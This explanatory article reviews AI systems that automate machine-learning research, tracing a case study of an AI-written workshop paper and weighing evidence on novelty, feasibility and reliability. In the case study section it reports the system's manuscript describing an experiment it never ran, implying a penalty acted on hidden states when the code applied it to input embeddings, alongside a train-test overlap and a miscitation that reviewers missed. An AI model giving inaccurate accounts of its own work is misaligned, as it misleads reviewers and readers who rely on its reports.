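# Novelty and reliability in AI systems that automate research, and the use of existing literature to limit errors

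## What automated-research systems do, and what novelty and reliability mean

An automated-research system is software built on language models that carries out several stages of research, from idea to written report, with little human help. Most such systems work in machine learning, where experiments are computer programs and need no laboratory. Their designers want ideas that nobody has published (novelty) and correct results and references (reliability). The existing literature can help with both, because a system can search it to check whether an idea is new and to find what has worked before.

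A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It learns from very large amounts of text to estimate how probable each possible next token is, given the tokens so far. Probable text is often but not always true, which is one reason a model can cite a paper that doesn't exist. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) defines an agent as a language model with tools that runs in a loop: the model writes a command or some code, a computer executes it, and the output goes back to the model as text for the next step.

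Attempts to automate discovery are much older than language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) starts the history with DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred molecular structures from mass-spectrometry data. BACON later searched for equations that fit numerical data and rediscovered known scientific laws, and Douglas Lenat's AM generated concepts and conjectures. In 1986 Don Swanson connected research on fish oil and blood viscosity with research on Raynaud's syndrome, which no publication had done, and so showed that a new hypothesis can be assembled from existing papers. King's own "robot scientist" Adam chose and physically ran experiments on yeast genes in the 2000s, and its successor Eve screened compounds for drug discovery. In 2024 The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university partners, went from idea to finished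 machine-learning paper, starting from human-written code templates. Its 2025 version wrote its own starting code. Systems from the autumn of 2026 go further. *ScientistTwo* (Pfister, 2026) describes a system that takes a problem from a human expert, sets up the strongest existing methods for it, tests its own hypotheses and puts the draft through simulated peer review. The system in *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) uses a coding agent for every step and checks the output of each stage against a rubric. Gusev and Bernal Neira dropped the fixed sequence of stages and gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic, a folder of papers and an instruction not to stop.

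### One question through the pipeline

Most systems still go through the same stages in some form. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages for The AI Scientist roughly as follows.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | A topic, sometimes with starting code | A title, a hypothesis and a list of experiments |
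| Literature search | The idea, turned into search queries | Related papers, and a decision to keep, revise or drop the idea |
| Experiment design | The surviving idea | A plan with datasets, comparisons and measurements |
| Running code | The plan | Saved numbers, error logs and plots |
| Analysis | Numbers and plots | Notes on the findings, and a choice of what to run next |
| Writing | Notes, plots and more retrieved papers | A manuscript with references |
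| Automated review | The manuscript | Scores, a list of weaknesses, and accept or reject |

One small paper from the 2025 version has an unusually full public record, because Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) released the original idea, the annotated manuscript, their own reading of the code and two of the outside reviews. The paper tests whether a penalty during training improves a neural network's compositional generalization, its ability to handle new combinations of parts it has already seen. The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a 1997 design that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read, called a "hidden state". The case is useful for seeing where errors enter, but it is poor evidence of how often they enter today because the language models behind this run are now old.

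Ideation began with the theme of a workshop on negative results at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The system generated about forty ideas in two batches, and people picked three to pursue. The recorded idea for this paper was a penalty that grows when the network's internal representation changes sharply from one symbol to the next. The workshop's reviewers asked why smoother representations should be more compositional, and a researcher who reviewed the paper on the blog Idle Words (2025) wrote that the core idea "just basically doesn't make sense". A weak rationale like this doesn't disrupt the later stages, because code can implement a penalty even if it is badly motivated.

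The next step is retrieval, which means fetching documents from an index by how well they match a query. The AI Scientist queries Semantic Scholar, a search index of scientific papers that software can use directly, and the model reads the results and can refine its search. Some indexes match on shared words and others on numerical encodings of meaning. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) describes pipelines that combine the two and then re-rank the candidates with a model that reads query and paper together. *How Far Are AI Scientists from Changing the World?* (Xie, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes cruder practice at the time, citing a finding that systems relied on keyword matching and often retrieved classic, possibly outdated papers. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that an overlooked competing method carries over unnoticed into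 the ideas, the manuscript and even the replies to reviewers.

The experimental plan has to include a baseline, the existing method that a new method competes with or builds on. Here the baseline was the same network without the penalty. The idea record also called for tests on SCAN and COGS, two published test sets for compositional generalization, and on translation and question-parsing tasks. The finished paper used only short synthetic arithmetic expressions, so its evidence was much narrower than the hypothesis. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study that sorts agents' failures by stage, classifies experiments that do not test the stated hypothesis as planning errors. The code can also later depart from the plan. *Agon* (2026), an account of another large research system, notes that this goes unnoticed unless someone compares the code with the plan.

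For each attempt at an experiment, the system writes a short plan and a script, then runs the script. If the script crashes, the system marks the attempt as buggy and uses the error message to try to fix it. A model that can read images checks the plots for missing legends and misleading displays. New attempts branch from those that pass, over four rounds: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove or change one component at a time to see what it contributes. At the end of each round, a language model picks the best branch, and the system repeats the chosen experiment with different random seeds.

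All this is good at catching programs that stop, but much worse at catching programs that run smoothly and measure the wrong thing. When Yamada and colleagues read the code, they found an overlap of about 57% between the training set and the test set. A study of generalization to new combinations needs a test set of examples the network has never seen, because a network can answer repeated items from memory. Fresh random seeds would probably not have exposed the fault, because every repeat builds the data the same way. Other runs have simpler faults. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, includes among its error types experiments on very few samples and scripts that the agent wrote but never ran.

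The analysis also contained mistakes. One caption incorrectly described the validation loss (the error on held-out examples during training). The text also contradicted a figure in which a model with an attention mechanism, which lets a network weigh different parts of its input, clearly outperformed the plain LSTM. The manuscript reported 100% accuracy for an LSTM with attention. Yamada and colleagues attributed this mainly to the task being easy, because accuracy fell significantly when they ran further tests on a more complex version.

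When writing the paper, the system searches Semantic Scholar again for references. The manuscript credited the LSTM to Goodfellow (2016) instead of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997). Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) lists this among the system's embarrassing citation errors. A less conspicuous but probably more harmful fault was that the text let readers suppose the penalty acted on the hidden states, when the code applied it to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent each symbol as it enters the network. One workshop reviewer's summary makes that mistake. The reviewer scored the paper 7, "Good paper, accept", and was confident in the assessment, so at least part of the approval was for an experiment that the system never ran.

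The last stage uses an LLM judge, a language model that scores ideas or papers in place of a human expert. The AI Scientist's judge writes five reviews of the manuscript and merges them into one decision. Lu and colleagues compared its decisions with real ones on ICLR papers from 2025 and measured a balanced accuracy of 66% (the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers). Human reviewers reached the same figure in an earlier consistency experiment at another conference, but the judge more often accepted papers that had been rejected (52% of them, against 17% for the human reviewers). Even perfect agreement with acceptance decisions would show only that a judge can predict what reviewers like, not that it can find faults in the data.

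Human reviewers gave the paper 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance at a workshop that took about 70% of submissions, but neither of the two published reviews mentions the overlap. Yamada and colleagues withdrew the paper, as they had agreed beforehand. The case was hand-picked, since they had run each idea several times and submitted the best manuscript. The overlap began in the code and affected the scores, plots and conclusions, and a reader of the manuscript alone had little chance of finding it. King calls every arrow between the parts of such a system a potential failure point. Here the arrows mattered as much as the parts, because each stage used the previous stage's output without checking it.

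### Novelty, feasibility and reliability

Novelty is how much an idea or result differs from published work. Feasibility is how likely it is that someone can carry out an idea with available methods, data and resources. Reliability is how often a system's reported results, references and conclusions are correct and supported by the work it did.

A judge can estimate an idea's novelty and feasibility before anyone tests it. In the first version of The AI Scientist, the model scores its own ideas from 1 to 10 on both. Reliability, by contrast, describes a system's record over many outputs, and measuring it requires someone to check the code, the data and the cited papers.

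Feasibility and reliability are different, though people often confuse them. The idea in the penalty paper was feasible, since the code ran and the paper got written. Its conclusion that the penalty does not help may be true, but an experiment with that much overlap is weak evidence for it. The penalty's failure does not itself make the paper unreliable. A correct report that an idea does not work is a reliable result, and the workshop existed to collect such reports.

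Correct results can also be old. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a partly automated screening of 700 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Of 200 graded candidate solutions, 63 were correct and 13 meaningful, most of them rediscoveries. A system could in principle be perfectly reliable and still prove only known theorems.

Psychologists who study creativity have a similar pair of demands in what they call the standard definition, under which a creative product must be both original and effective. Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, explain why a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of the other. An airplane made of cinderblocks is highly original and useless, and a reinvented wheel is useful and unoriginal, yet both do well if one simply adds the two scores. They propose multiplying instead:

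$$C = O^{\beta} \times U^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

Here $O$ is originality and $U$ is usefulness, each between 0 and 1, and the exponents set how much each counts. With equal weights, an idea with an originality of 0.9 and a usefulness of 0.1 scores 0.3, whereas a plain average would give 0.5. If either value is zero, the score is zero. The weights can be chosen, and Kim and Runco suggest that pure science may favour originality while applied research may favour usefulness.

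Effective research requires a feasible idea, an informative experiment, and an accurate report of that experiment. A high feasibility score is evidence only of the first.

### Two uses of the literature

A system can search the literature to make an idea more different from published work or to ground the idea in that work. Both uses begin with the same queries to the same index, so a description of a system as "using the literature" may leave unclear which one is meant.

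A novelty check searches for earlier work that resembles an idea, and the system discards or revises the idea depending on what it finds. The first version of The AI Scientist ran up to ten rounds of queries and dropped ideas that were too close in meaning to an existing paper. One form of literature grounding instead ties proposals to earlier work. The system retrieves papers and builds the proposal from their content, such as a method known to work, a dataset or an unresolved finding. Kong and colleagues give the example of SciPIP, which bases its ideas on retrieved papers. Designers often want both, although grounding builds on the kind of close match that a novelty check treats as a reason to drop an idea. Lu and colleagues say that the literature module of their later version should make proposals "both grounded and new", a phrase that leaves open how close an idea may stay to its sources.

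The two uses of literature also fail in different ways. An idea passes a novelty check if the search finds nothing, whether the idea is new or the search was poor. When a search for material to build on finds nothing, the gap is at least visible. The greater risk in grounding comes from the papers the search does find. Kong and colleagues note that retrieval does not ensure that a source is correct, that it is the right version, or that the system represents it faithfully.

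Novelty checks and grounding also differ in what they can do for reliability. Even a thorough novelty check on the penalty idea would have missed the 57% overlap, because it compares ideas and doesn't examine the data. Grounding might have helped, because SCAN and COGS come with fixed training and test sets. An experiment that kept to those sets would have had far less room to create an overlap of its own, though someone would still have had to read the plots correctly.

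## Why more novel ideas fail more often

A new, feasible idea can still be wrong. How often a system reports wrong ideas as right depends on how good its experiments are and on what share of its ideas are right to begin with. A push for novelty probably lowers that share.

### Prior odds

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, worked this out for biomedicine. The prior odds $R$ are the number of true hypotheses for every false one among those that researchers test. The power, $1-\beta$, is the chance that a test comes out positive when the hypothesis is true. The false-positive rate, $\alpha$, is the chance that it comes out positive when the hypothesis is false. The share of positive results that are true is then

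$$\frac{(1-\beta)R}{(1-\beta)R + \alpha}$$

In machine learning, the hypothesis is usually that a new method beats a baseline, so $\alpha$ is the chance that a method with no real advantage appears to beat it.

Suppose 1,000 hypotheses are tested with a power of 0.8 and an $\alpha$ of 0.05. If half of them are true ($R = 1$), 400 of the 500 true hypotheses and 25 of the 500 false ones test positive, so 94% of the positive results are true. If 1 in 10 is true ($R = 1/9$), 80 true hypotheses and 45 false ones test positive, and the share falls to 64%. If 1 in 50 is true ($R = 1/49$), 16 true ones and 49 false ones test positive, and the share is 25%, even though the tests are equally good in all three cases. *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) gives a more convenient form of the same rule, in which a positive result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by $(1-\beta)/\alpha$,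 or 16 here. A single positive result therefore makes a hypothesis more likely true than false only if the odds were already better than 1 to 16.

The calculation so far assumes one test per hypothesis, reported faithfully. If a system tests a false idea ten times independently and reports the best result, the chance of at least one false positive rises from 5% to $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Ioannidis derived this for separate teams working on the same question, but the arithmetic is the same for one system making ten attempts. Ioannidis also added a term for bias, the share of would-be negative results that researchers present as positive. The table applies both adjustments to the example, with bias set at 10%.

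| True hypotheses among those tested | Positive results that are true: one test | One test, with 10% bias | Best of ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 85% | 71% |
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 39% | 22% |
| 1 in 50 | 25% | 10% | 5% |

If a system reports the best of ten tries, a positive result multiplies the odds that the idea is right by only about 2.5. Automated systems are prone to this problem because they can make many tries with little effort. The AI Scientist keeps the best branch after every round of experiments, and Yamada and colleagues then chose the best of several manuscripts. Tries on the same data are not fully independent, so a real system's chance of a false positive would usually be below 40%. Choosing the best branch also does little harm if the system then tests it on data not used to choose it. In 2005, Ioannidis already gave artificial intelligence as an example of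 research with unsettled analytical methods and reports of only the "best" results.

Repetition helps when the system requires the repeats to agree. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) showed in *Most Published Research Findings Are False* that replication raises the share of positive findings that are true. In the example with 1 true hypothesis in 50, requiring two independent positive results raises the share from 25% to 84%, but it also reduces the number of true hypotheses that pass, from 16 of 20 to about 13. The repeats have to be independent, so rerunning the same flawed code with new random seeds doesn't count.

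Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a critique also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, object that the formula gives studies so little evidential weight that its conclusion is partly circular, though they agree that false claims are more common than many people suspect. The formula does treat a result that barely passes the threshold the same as an overwhelming one. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes that it also classifies every hypothesis as true or false, which is hard to do for a training method that helps by a tenth of a percentage point. The paper also notes that critics found the assumed priors too pessimistic. These are good objections to the claim that most findings are false, but they matter less for comparing bold and cautious systems, because Bayes' rule implies that if the tests are equally good, a smaller share of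 positive results is true when the hypotheses are less likely.

### When a new idea is a long shot

The formula doesn't include novelty, so linking novelty to failure requires assuming that novel hypotheses have lower prior odds. There are decent reasons to assume this. A small variation on a method that works is supported by some of the evidence for that method, while an idea far from anything published has no such support. Also, if an idea is obvious, easy to test and likely to work, somebody has probably tested it, so the remaining untested ideas are more likely to be bad. A novelty check can strengthen this selection effect by removing the ideas closest to known successes. It would also remove known failures if researchers published them more often.

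The assumption does not hold when an idea has gone untested for some reason other than being unlikely. Both halves of Don Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis had published support, and it was new only because few people read both literatures. A new instrument or dataset can also make a plausible old question testable for the first time.

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built a search for ideas of this kind. They broke 16,068 papers on language models into 273 recurring building blocks, each a short description of a technique, an objective or an evaluation method. They trained one model on which blocks tend to occur together in a paper, to score how coherent a combination is. They trained another to estimate how close a combination is to the past work of existing authors, which Artiles and colleagues call its availability. The search looks for coherent combinations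 that few researchers are in a position to propose.

They tested the scores by rebuilding everything from papers published before 2025, ranking 1.14 million combinations of three blocks, and checking the top 10,000 against the 2,424 combinations that appeared in 2025 papers. Ranking by coherence alone matched 762 of them, about 36 times as many as chance. As they put more weight on unavailability, the number of matches fell to 453, then to 31, then to zero. Much of this drop comes from the design of the test, because people seldom publish combinations that nobody is in a position to propose, whether or not they would work. Among combinations whose blocks had never before appeared together in a paper, a moderate weight on unavailability raised the matches from 29 to 40, but a heavier weight lowered them to 16.

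Artiles and colleagues also ran 40 ideas, ten from each of four methods, through automated experiments, and an LLM judge compared the resulting reports. The coherent but unavailable ideas had the best average rank, 0.63 on a scale where 1 is the top, followed by ideas selected by Claude Opus 4.7 (0.57), ideas selected by Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.50), and random combinations (0.30). Ten ideas per method are too few to separate the first two, the judge scored the reports rather than the truth of their results, and two of the researchers co-founded a company that sells research-discovery tools. Even so, the random combinations did much worse than the rest. This suggests that an idea's chance of success depends more on whether its parts fit together than on how far it is from other people's work. Searching only for distance does not help a system tell coherent ideas from incoherent ones.

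### Breadth against validity

Theoretical work on language generation has found a similar conflict without assuming anything about priors. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) define a language as any infinite set of strings. An adversary picks a language from a countable list of candidates and reveals its members one at a time. After each one, an algorithm must output a string, without being told whether it was right. The algorithm succeeds if, from some point on, it outputs only members that it has not yet seen. They proved that a single algorithm can succeed for every countable list. This was surprising because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown that the apparently similar task of identifying the language is impossible for most interesting lists. However, the algorithm may end up drawing its strings from a narrow part of the language.

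An example with whole numbers, adapted from one of theirs, shows why an algorithm cannot guarantee both that it avoids errors and that it eventually produces every valid answer. Suppose the hidden set is either all the integers or all the integers from some starting point upward. After seeing −3, 0, 2 and 7 from the set, an algorithm can safely answer 8, and it can continue forever by adding one to the largest number so far, but it will then never produce −4. If it does try −4, it is wrong whenever the set starts at −3, and no finite number of examples can rule out a starting point.

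*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proved that this holds generally. It calls a generator consistent if the chance that it can output anything outside the language, or anything already in its training data, goes to zero as the training data grow. A generator has breadth if the chance that it can output every unseen member goes to one. When identification is impossible for a list of candidates, no generator that writes one token at a time can have both properties. If the set of things a generator can output eventually stops changing, this is true even when the generator is allowed to miss a finite number of members.

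If members of the language stand for true hypotheses and examples stand for published findings, the theorem suggests that a system cannot be both adventurous and right when it learns only from positive examples. But Kalavasis and colleagues also proved that consistency and breadth are compatible, for every countable list, if the algorithm also receives examples of strings outside the language. An experiment that refutes a hypothesis supplies such an example.

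The impossibility result also covers language models that call a code interpreter, because a generator could simulate the interpreter and so gets no information from it about the hidden language. Avoiding the result takes information from outside, such as how a method performs on real data. The positive theorem describes what happens in the limit with correctly labelled negative examples, whereas real experiments mislabel some hypotheses and stop when the budget runs out. The theorems therefore don't settle whether systems that experiment will do well, but they do suggest that failed experiments are worth keeping, and the published literature contains few of them.

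### Ideas on paper and ideas carried out

The first large comparison of human and model ideas, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, dates from the summer of 2024 and used a model that is now long out of date. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each on prompting, which means getting better results from a language model by changing its instructions. Each idea addressed one of seven topics, such as factuality or bias. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. It retrieved up to 120 papers per topic from Semantic Scholar, generated 4,000 short ideas, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest in pairwise contests. Only about 200 ideas were left to rank, so the agent's ideas were much less varied than their original number suggests.

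Another language model then rewrote all the ideas, including the human ones, in one style. In a small check, experts did no better than chance at telling the rewritten human and AI ideas apart. A pool of 79 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, scored them from 1 to 10. For novelty, the human ideas averaged 4.84 and the agent's 5.64, a statistically significant difference. When Si re-ranked the agent's ideas by hand, their average novelty score was 5.81. For feasibility, the human ideas averaged 6.61 and the agent's 6.34, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

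The study is weak evidence that models trade feasibility for novelty, though people often cite it for that claim. Across all the reviews, the correlation between novelty and feasibility was −0.07, which is practically zero. Reviewers even expected the more novel ideas to work better, with a correlation of 0.36 between novelty and expected effectiveness, the opposite of what one would expect from the argument from prior odds. Their overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and barely with feasibility (0.10). A designer who picks ideas by such scores is therefore selecting for novelty, even if unintentionally.

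There are also reasons not to rely too heavily on the scores. Si and colleagues split the reviewers in half and checked whether the halves agreed on which ideas were among the best and which among the worst. The halves agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The human ideas also may not have been the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas.

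For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited researchers, who averaged about 15 papers each, to carry out the ideas. They assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics, without saying whether a person or the agent had written them. Of the 66 researchers who signed on, 43 finished, carrying out 19 human ideas and 24 from the agent. Participants had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and wrote up their results as short papers. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, also blind to the source of the ideas, read the papers and code and wrote 181 reviews.

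| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | Model ideas, on paper | Model ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The scores of the model ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but the difference is not significant when each idea is treated as one data point. It becomes significant for everything except novelty when each review is counted separately, but several reviews of the same project are hardly independent. It is therefore well supported that the model ideas lost their advantage, but uncertain whether they ended up worse.

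Poor implementation doesn't seem to explain the drop, because reviewers rated both groups as about equally faithful to the original ideas and gave their code the same average score. Some of the model's proposals were unrealistic in ways that reviewers had not penalised when they judged the written ideas. One called for a dataset that does not exist, and six involved studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. When Si and colleagues removed those six ideas from the analysis, the drop was still larger for model ideas.

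A better explanation is that reviewers who see only a written idea tend to assume it will work. One reviewer, who called the outcome "pretty hard to predict", judged the idea good enough for any conference if the experiments succeeded. When reviewers could see results, almost all of them considered performance, and they also noticed missing baselines, poor metrics and high computing requirements that earlier reviews had not mentioned.

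Novelty scores also fell, by a full point, even though the methods had not changed. The reviewers' judgement must have changed, perhaps because a finished paper makes it easier to see what a method does and which existing methods it resembles. Novelty scores before and after execution were almost unrelated, with correlations of −0.02 for the model ideas and −0.08 for the human ones. The study had so few projects, and its reviewers agreed so little, that it could have missed a modest relationship. Still, anyone who uses novelty scores from before execution to choose which ideas to fund, or which a machine should run, is relying on a relationship that this study looked for and did not find.

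The study compares ideas by source, so it does not show that the more novel ideas failed more often. As a group, the model's ideas looked more novel and lost more. This fits the argument from prior odds, but it would also happen if the model simply wrote attractive proposals. It is also unclear how far the result applies to current models, or to research that needs more than clever prompts.

### Scientists rate hypotheses about their own papers

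Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, covered many more fields and models, but nobody carried out the ideas. They collected 121,640 preprints posted after 2023, most of them in biology and medicine, with fewer from chemistry and the social sciences. A language model extracted each paper's question and background but not its hypotheses, and a filter removed passages that revealed them. Then 26 models proposed hypotheses. Nineteen were ordinary chat models, five were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and two were agents that search the web. All 26 date from 2025 or earlier.

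Bao and colleagues invited 112,101 scientists to rate five of these hypotheses each, all written for the scientist's own paper. Only about 6% (6,749) took part, but they closely resembled non-respondents in age, output, citations and earlier use of AI. Of those who took part, 5,259 provided the 25,139 complete sets of ratings. Each set scores one hypothesis from 1 to 9 on how novel it is, how feasible it would be to design an experiment to test it, how probable it is, and how willing the scientist would be to adopt it.

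Software measured how closely each hypothesis resembled the scientist's own, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. A rise of 0.1 in similarity went with ratings about 0.34 points higher for probability, 0.23 points higher for feasibility and 0.32 points lower for novelty. Probability mattered most for willingness to adopt a hypothesis. When a scientist rated one hypothesis a point more probable than another, willingness rose by 0.31 points, compared with 0.13 for a point of feasibility and 0.12 for a point of novelty. Social scientists gave probability somewhat less weight than biologists and medical researchers did.

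This is nearly the reverse of what Si and colleagues found in 2024, when more novel ideas tended to get higher overall scores. But the questions were different. A scientist who adopts a hypothesis may spend a year on it, while a reviewer risks nothing if somebody else's proposal fails. A system trained on reviewers' scores could therefore select ideas with a quite different level of risk from one trained on scientists' choices.

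Bao and colleagues also counted null hypotheses, which state that one thing has no effect on another or no relationship with it. Human authors seldom propose them, and all 26 models, including the agents with web access, proposed them even less often. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of null results in the literature, which gives models few examples to learn from. The same shortage of negative examples matters in the theorems on generation. They also examined 39 million papers in medicine and the social sciences. The share of abstracts with no null claims had been falling, but it rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The timing suggests that language models caused the rise, but it doesn't prove that they did.

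The reasoning models produced more varied hypotheses than the chat models, whose hypotheses for the same paper tended to be similar. So the narrow range of ideas that Si and colleagues saw from their agent is not a fixed property of language models, although even the reasoning models rarely hypothesized a null result.

LLM judges are an imperfect substitute for scarce expert raters. Bao and colleagues gave three judges the same instructions as the scientists, and no judge's scores correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any measure. A judge that could search the web did best, but searching helped only marginally. The judges also bunched their scores in the upper middle of the scale, and urging them to use the extremes hardly helped. Part of the weakness comes from asking for scores rather than comparisons. When the web-searching judge scored hypotheses one by one, it gave the higher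 score to the hypothesis that the scientist found more novel in only 43% of pairs. When asked directly which of two was more novel, it agreed with the scientist 61% of the time, although rewording the question in a logically equivalent way could change the judges' answers.

For comparison, pairs of human reviewers at 46 conferences agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. A small open model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings reached 69% for novelty in biology. A model can therefore partly learn expert taste, but a general-purpose model given a list of criteria doesn't have it. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites related work in which language models' reviews focused on technical validity and addressed novelty less than expert reviews did.

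### How much of this is familiarity?

All these ratings are open to doubt. A familiar idea is less surprising, and it is also easier to believe and to imagine carrying out. Raters would therefore report a trade-off between novelty and feasibility even if unfamiliar ideas succeeded just as often as familiar ones.

The similarity results of Bao and colleagues look like an example of this effect, but they could also reflect justified confidence. The raters had already done the studies in question, so a hypothesis close to their own resembled something they had tested and perhaps confirmed, which is a good reason to call it feasible and probable. The survey cannot separate justified confidence from partiality, because nobody tested the hypotheses. Among hypotheses that they scored equally for novelty, feasibility and probability, scientists were still more willing to adopt those more similar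 to their own. This points towards partiality, though it could also reflect a sensible preference for work that suits their skills and equipment.

Familiarity also makes the LLM judges' poor results harder to interpret, because the judges were scored on how well they matched each author's own opinion. A judge without information about the author's history can't reproduce a preference that stems from it. Bao and colleagues found that giving the judges the author's own hypotheses improved agreement in most settings, though not significantly for the judge that searched the web.

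Reviewers in the 2024 study by Si and colleagues did not see novelty and feasibility as opposed, although a strong version of the objection predicts that raters always will. They were scoring other people's proposals in a narrow field where almost anything was feasible. Familiarity probably matters most when people judge ideas next to their own work.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on raters. The arithmetic of prior odds and repeated tries holds whatever anyone thinks of an idea, although it assumes that novel ideas are less likely to be true. The theorems on breadth and validity don't depend on opinion either, nor does the shortage of null hypotheses, which was measured with a text classifier. The matches that Artiles and colleagues found with 2025 papers still depend partly on human judgment, because a paper has to get past reviewers who have their own sense of what is familiar.

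The most useful evidence here is the fall in effectiveness scores in the execution study. Reviewers based those scores on measured results compared with baselines, for projects that researchers had received at random. Familiarity may have distorted what reviewers expected of an idea on paper, but it cannot make a method fail to beat its baseline. The model ideas ended at 4.13 on a scale where 3 means mostly on par with existing methods and 5 means mixed results, and the human ideas were not much better at 4.78. Testing whether novelty itself lowers the odds of success would require choosing ideas at several measured distances from published work and carrying them all out. At about 100 hours per idea, this would be a lot of work for human researchers. An automated system could do it with far less human labor, provided that its results were reliable enough.

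## Design choices that favour novelty or reliability

Designers set much of the balance between novelty and reliability when they choose what a system starts from. They also shift it through the idea prompt, the score that selects ideas, the rule for ending experiments and the choice of which papers to show. Few studies vary these choices one at a time. Most of the evidence comes from comparing whole systems, which also differ in their language models.

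### The starting point

The AI Scientist has two modes. In the template-based mode, a person supplies a short working program that reproduces a standard training run, such as training a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. The system proposes variations on an archive of earlier ideas, then tests one by editing the program and running up to five experiments. If an experiment crashes, the system can try to fix it up to four times. It can only test ideas that can be tried by editing this program, which limits novelty, but it starts from a baseline that already works.

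In the template-free mode, Lu and colleagues give the system only a broad topic. It drafts proposals that resemble a paper's abstract, looks for datasets in a public repository and writes all the code itself. This allows far more varied questions, but the system must also build the baseline, the data and the measurements, and it can get any of them wrong. The overlap between training and test data in the penalty paper, for example, arose in synthetic data that the system had generated. A broad topic does not guarantee originality either, since Lu and colleagues list naive and underdeveloped ideas among the common failures.

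Jr. AI Scientist, from the University of Tokyo, starts with one published paper, including its source text and complete code. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, modelled the system on a new student whose supervisor hands over a paper and asks for an improvement. A language model lists the paper's limitations and proposes ways to overcome them, and a literature search flags ideas that need revising because they resemble earlier work. A coding agent then implements the idea in the original code. The system doesn't have to invent a baseline or a test, but everything it produces extends that one paper.

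DeepScientist, from Westlake University, starts from leading methods for three machine-learning tasks, which people had already reproduced. In *DeepScientist*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that systems without a defined goal tend to recombine existing methods blindly. If they are right, a narrow goal could improve both novelty and reliability, although a method can outperform the leading methods without containing a new idea.

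Google's Co-Scientist works mainly in biomedicine and leaves the laboratory work to people. A scientist writes a research goal, which can be one sentence or come with hundreds of papers, and the system returns ranked hypotheses and experimental protocols (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*). Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, specifies the least at the start, giving an ordinary coding agent one or two sentences about an area and leaving it to write and choose its own question.

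| System | Starting point | How it selects | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, template-based | A short working program | The model's own scores for interestingness, novelty and feasibility | Automate research from idea to paper |
| The AI Scientist, template-free | A broad topic | A model picks the best experiment after each stage | The same, with more open-ended exploration |
| Jr. AI Scientist | One paper and its code | The first working version that beats the baseline | Improve on a given paper, as a new student would |
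| Co-Scientist | A scientist's research goal | A tournament of paired debates | Help scientists find new, testable hypotheses |
| DeepScientist | A leading method and its code | Estimated value plus a bonus for exploration, then a test against the baseline | Surpass the best human-designed methods |
| Fujimura's agent | An area described in a sentence or two | The sum of five scores, three of which reward surprise | Let the AI formulate the question |

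### The wording of the prompt

The idea prompt in the template-based AI Scientist describes the model as an "ambitious AI PhD student" who wants to publish a significant paper. This wording presumably encourages bold proposals, but it is hard to know how strongly without running the same system with a more cautious prompt.

Fujimura recorded 13 development runs, changing the instructions each time. When the instructions listed "problems of the AI era" as welcome, 9 of 16 candidate questions from one model and 8 of 11 from another concerned AI or tools for it. When the instructions specified computer science researchers and practitioners as the readers, one run produced 11 candidates about computer systems and none about AI. After a later version removed the reference to computer science and suggested looking for societal problems in open data, 14 of 15 candidates concerned such problems.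 These were not controlled comparisons, because other instructions and sometimes the model also changed, and the classifications were Fujimura's own.

The sentences clearly coincided with a change of subject, but it is less certain whether they made the questions any more novel. When Fujimura left the description of the area almost unchanged between two runs, the second run repeated about seven of the first run's candidates, although neither run had access to the other. Of the second run's 15 candidates, 7 concerned compression, storage, caching or deduplication. These topics resembled the limits that the instructions had placed on the run, and the model had apparently drawn on those limits for its candidates.

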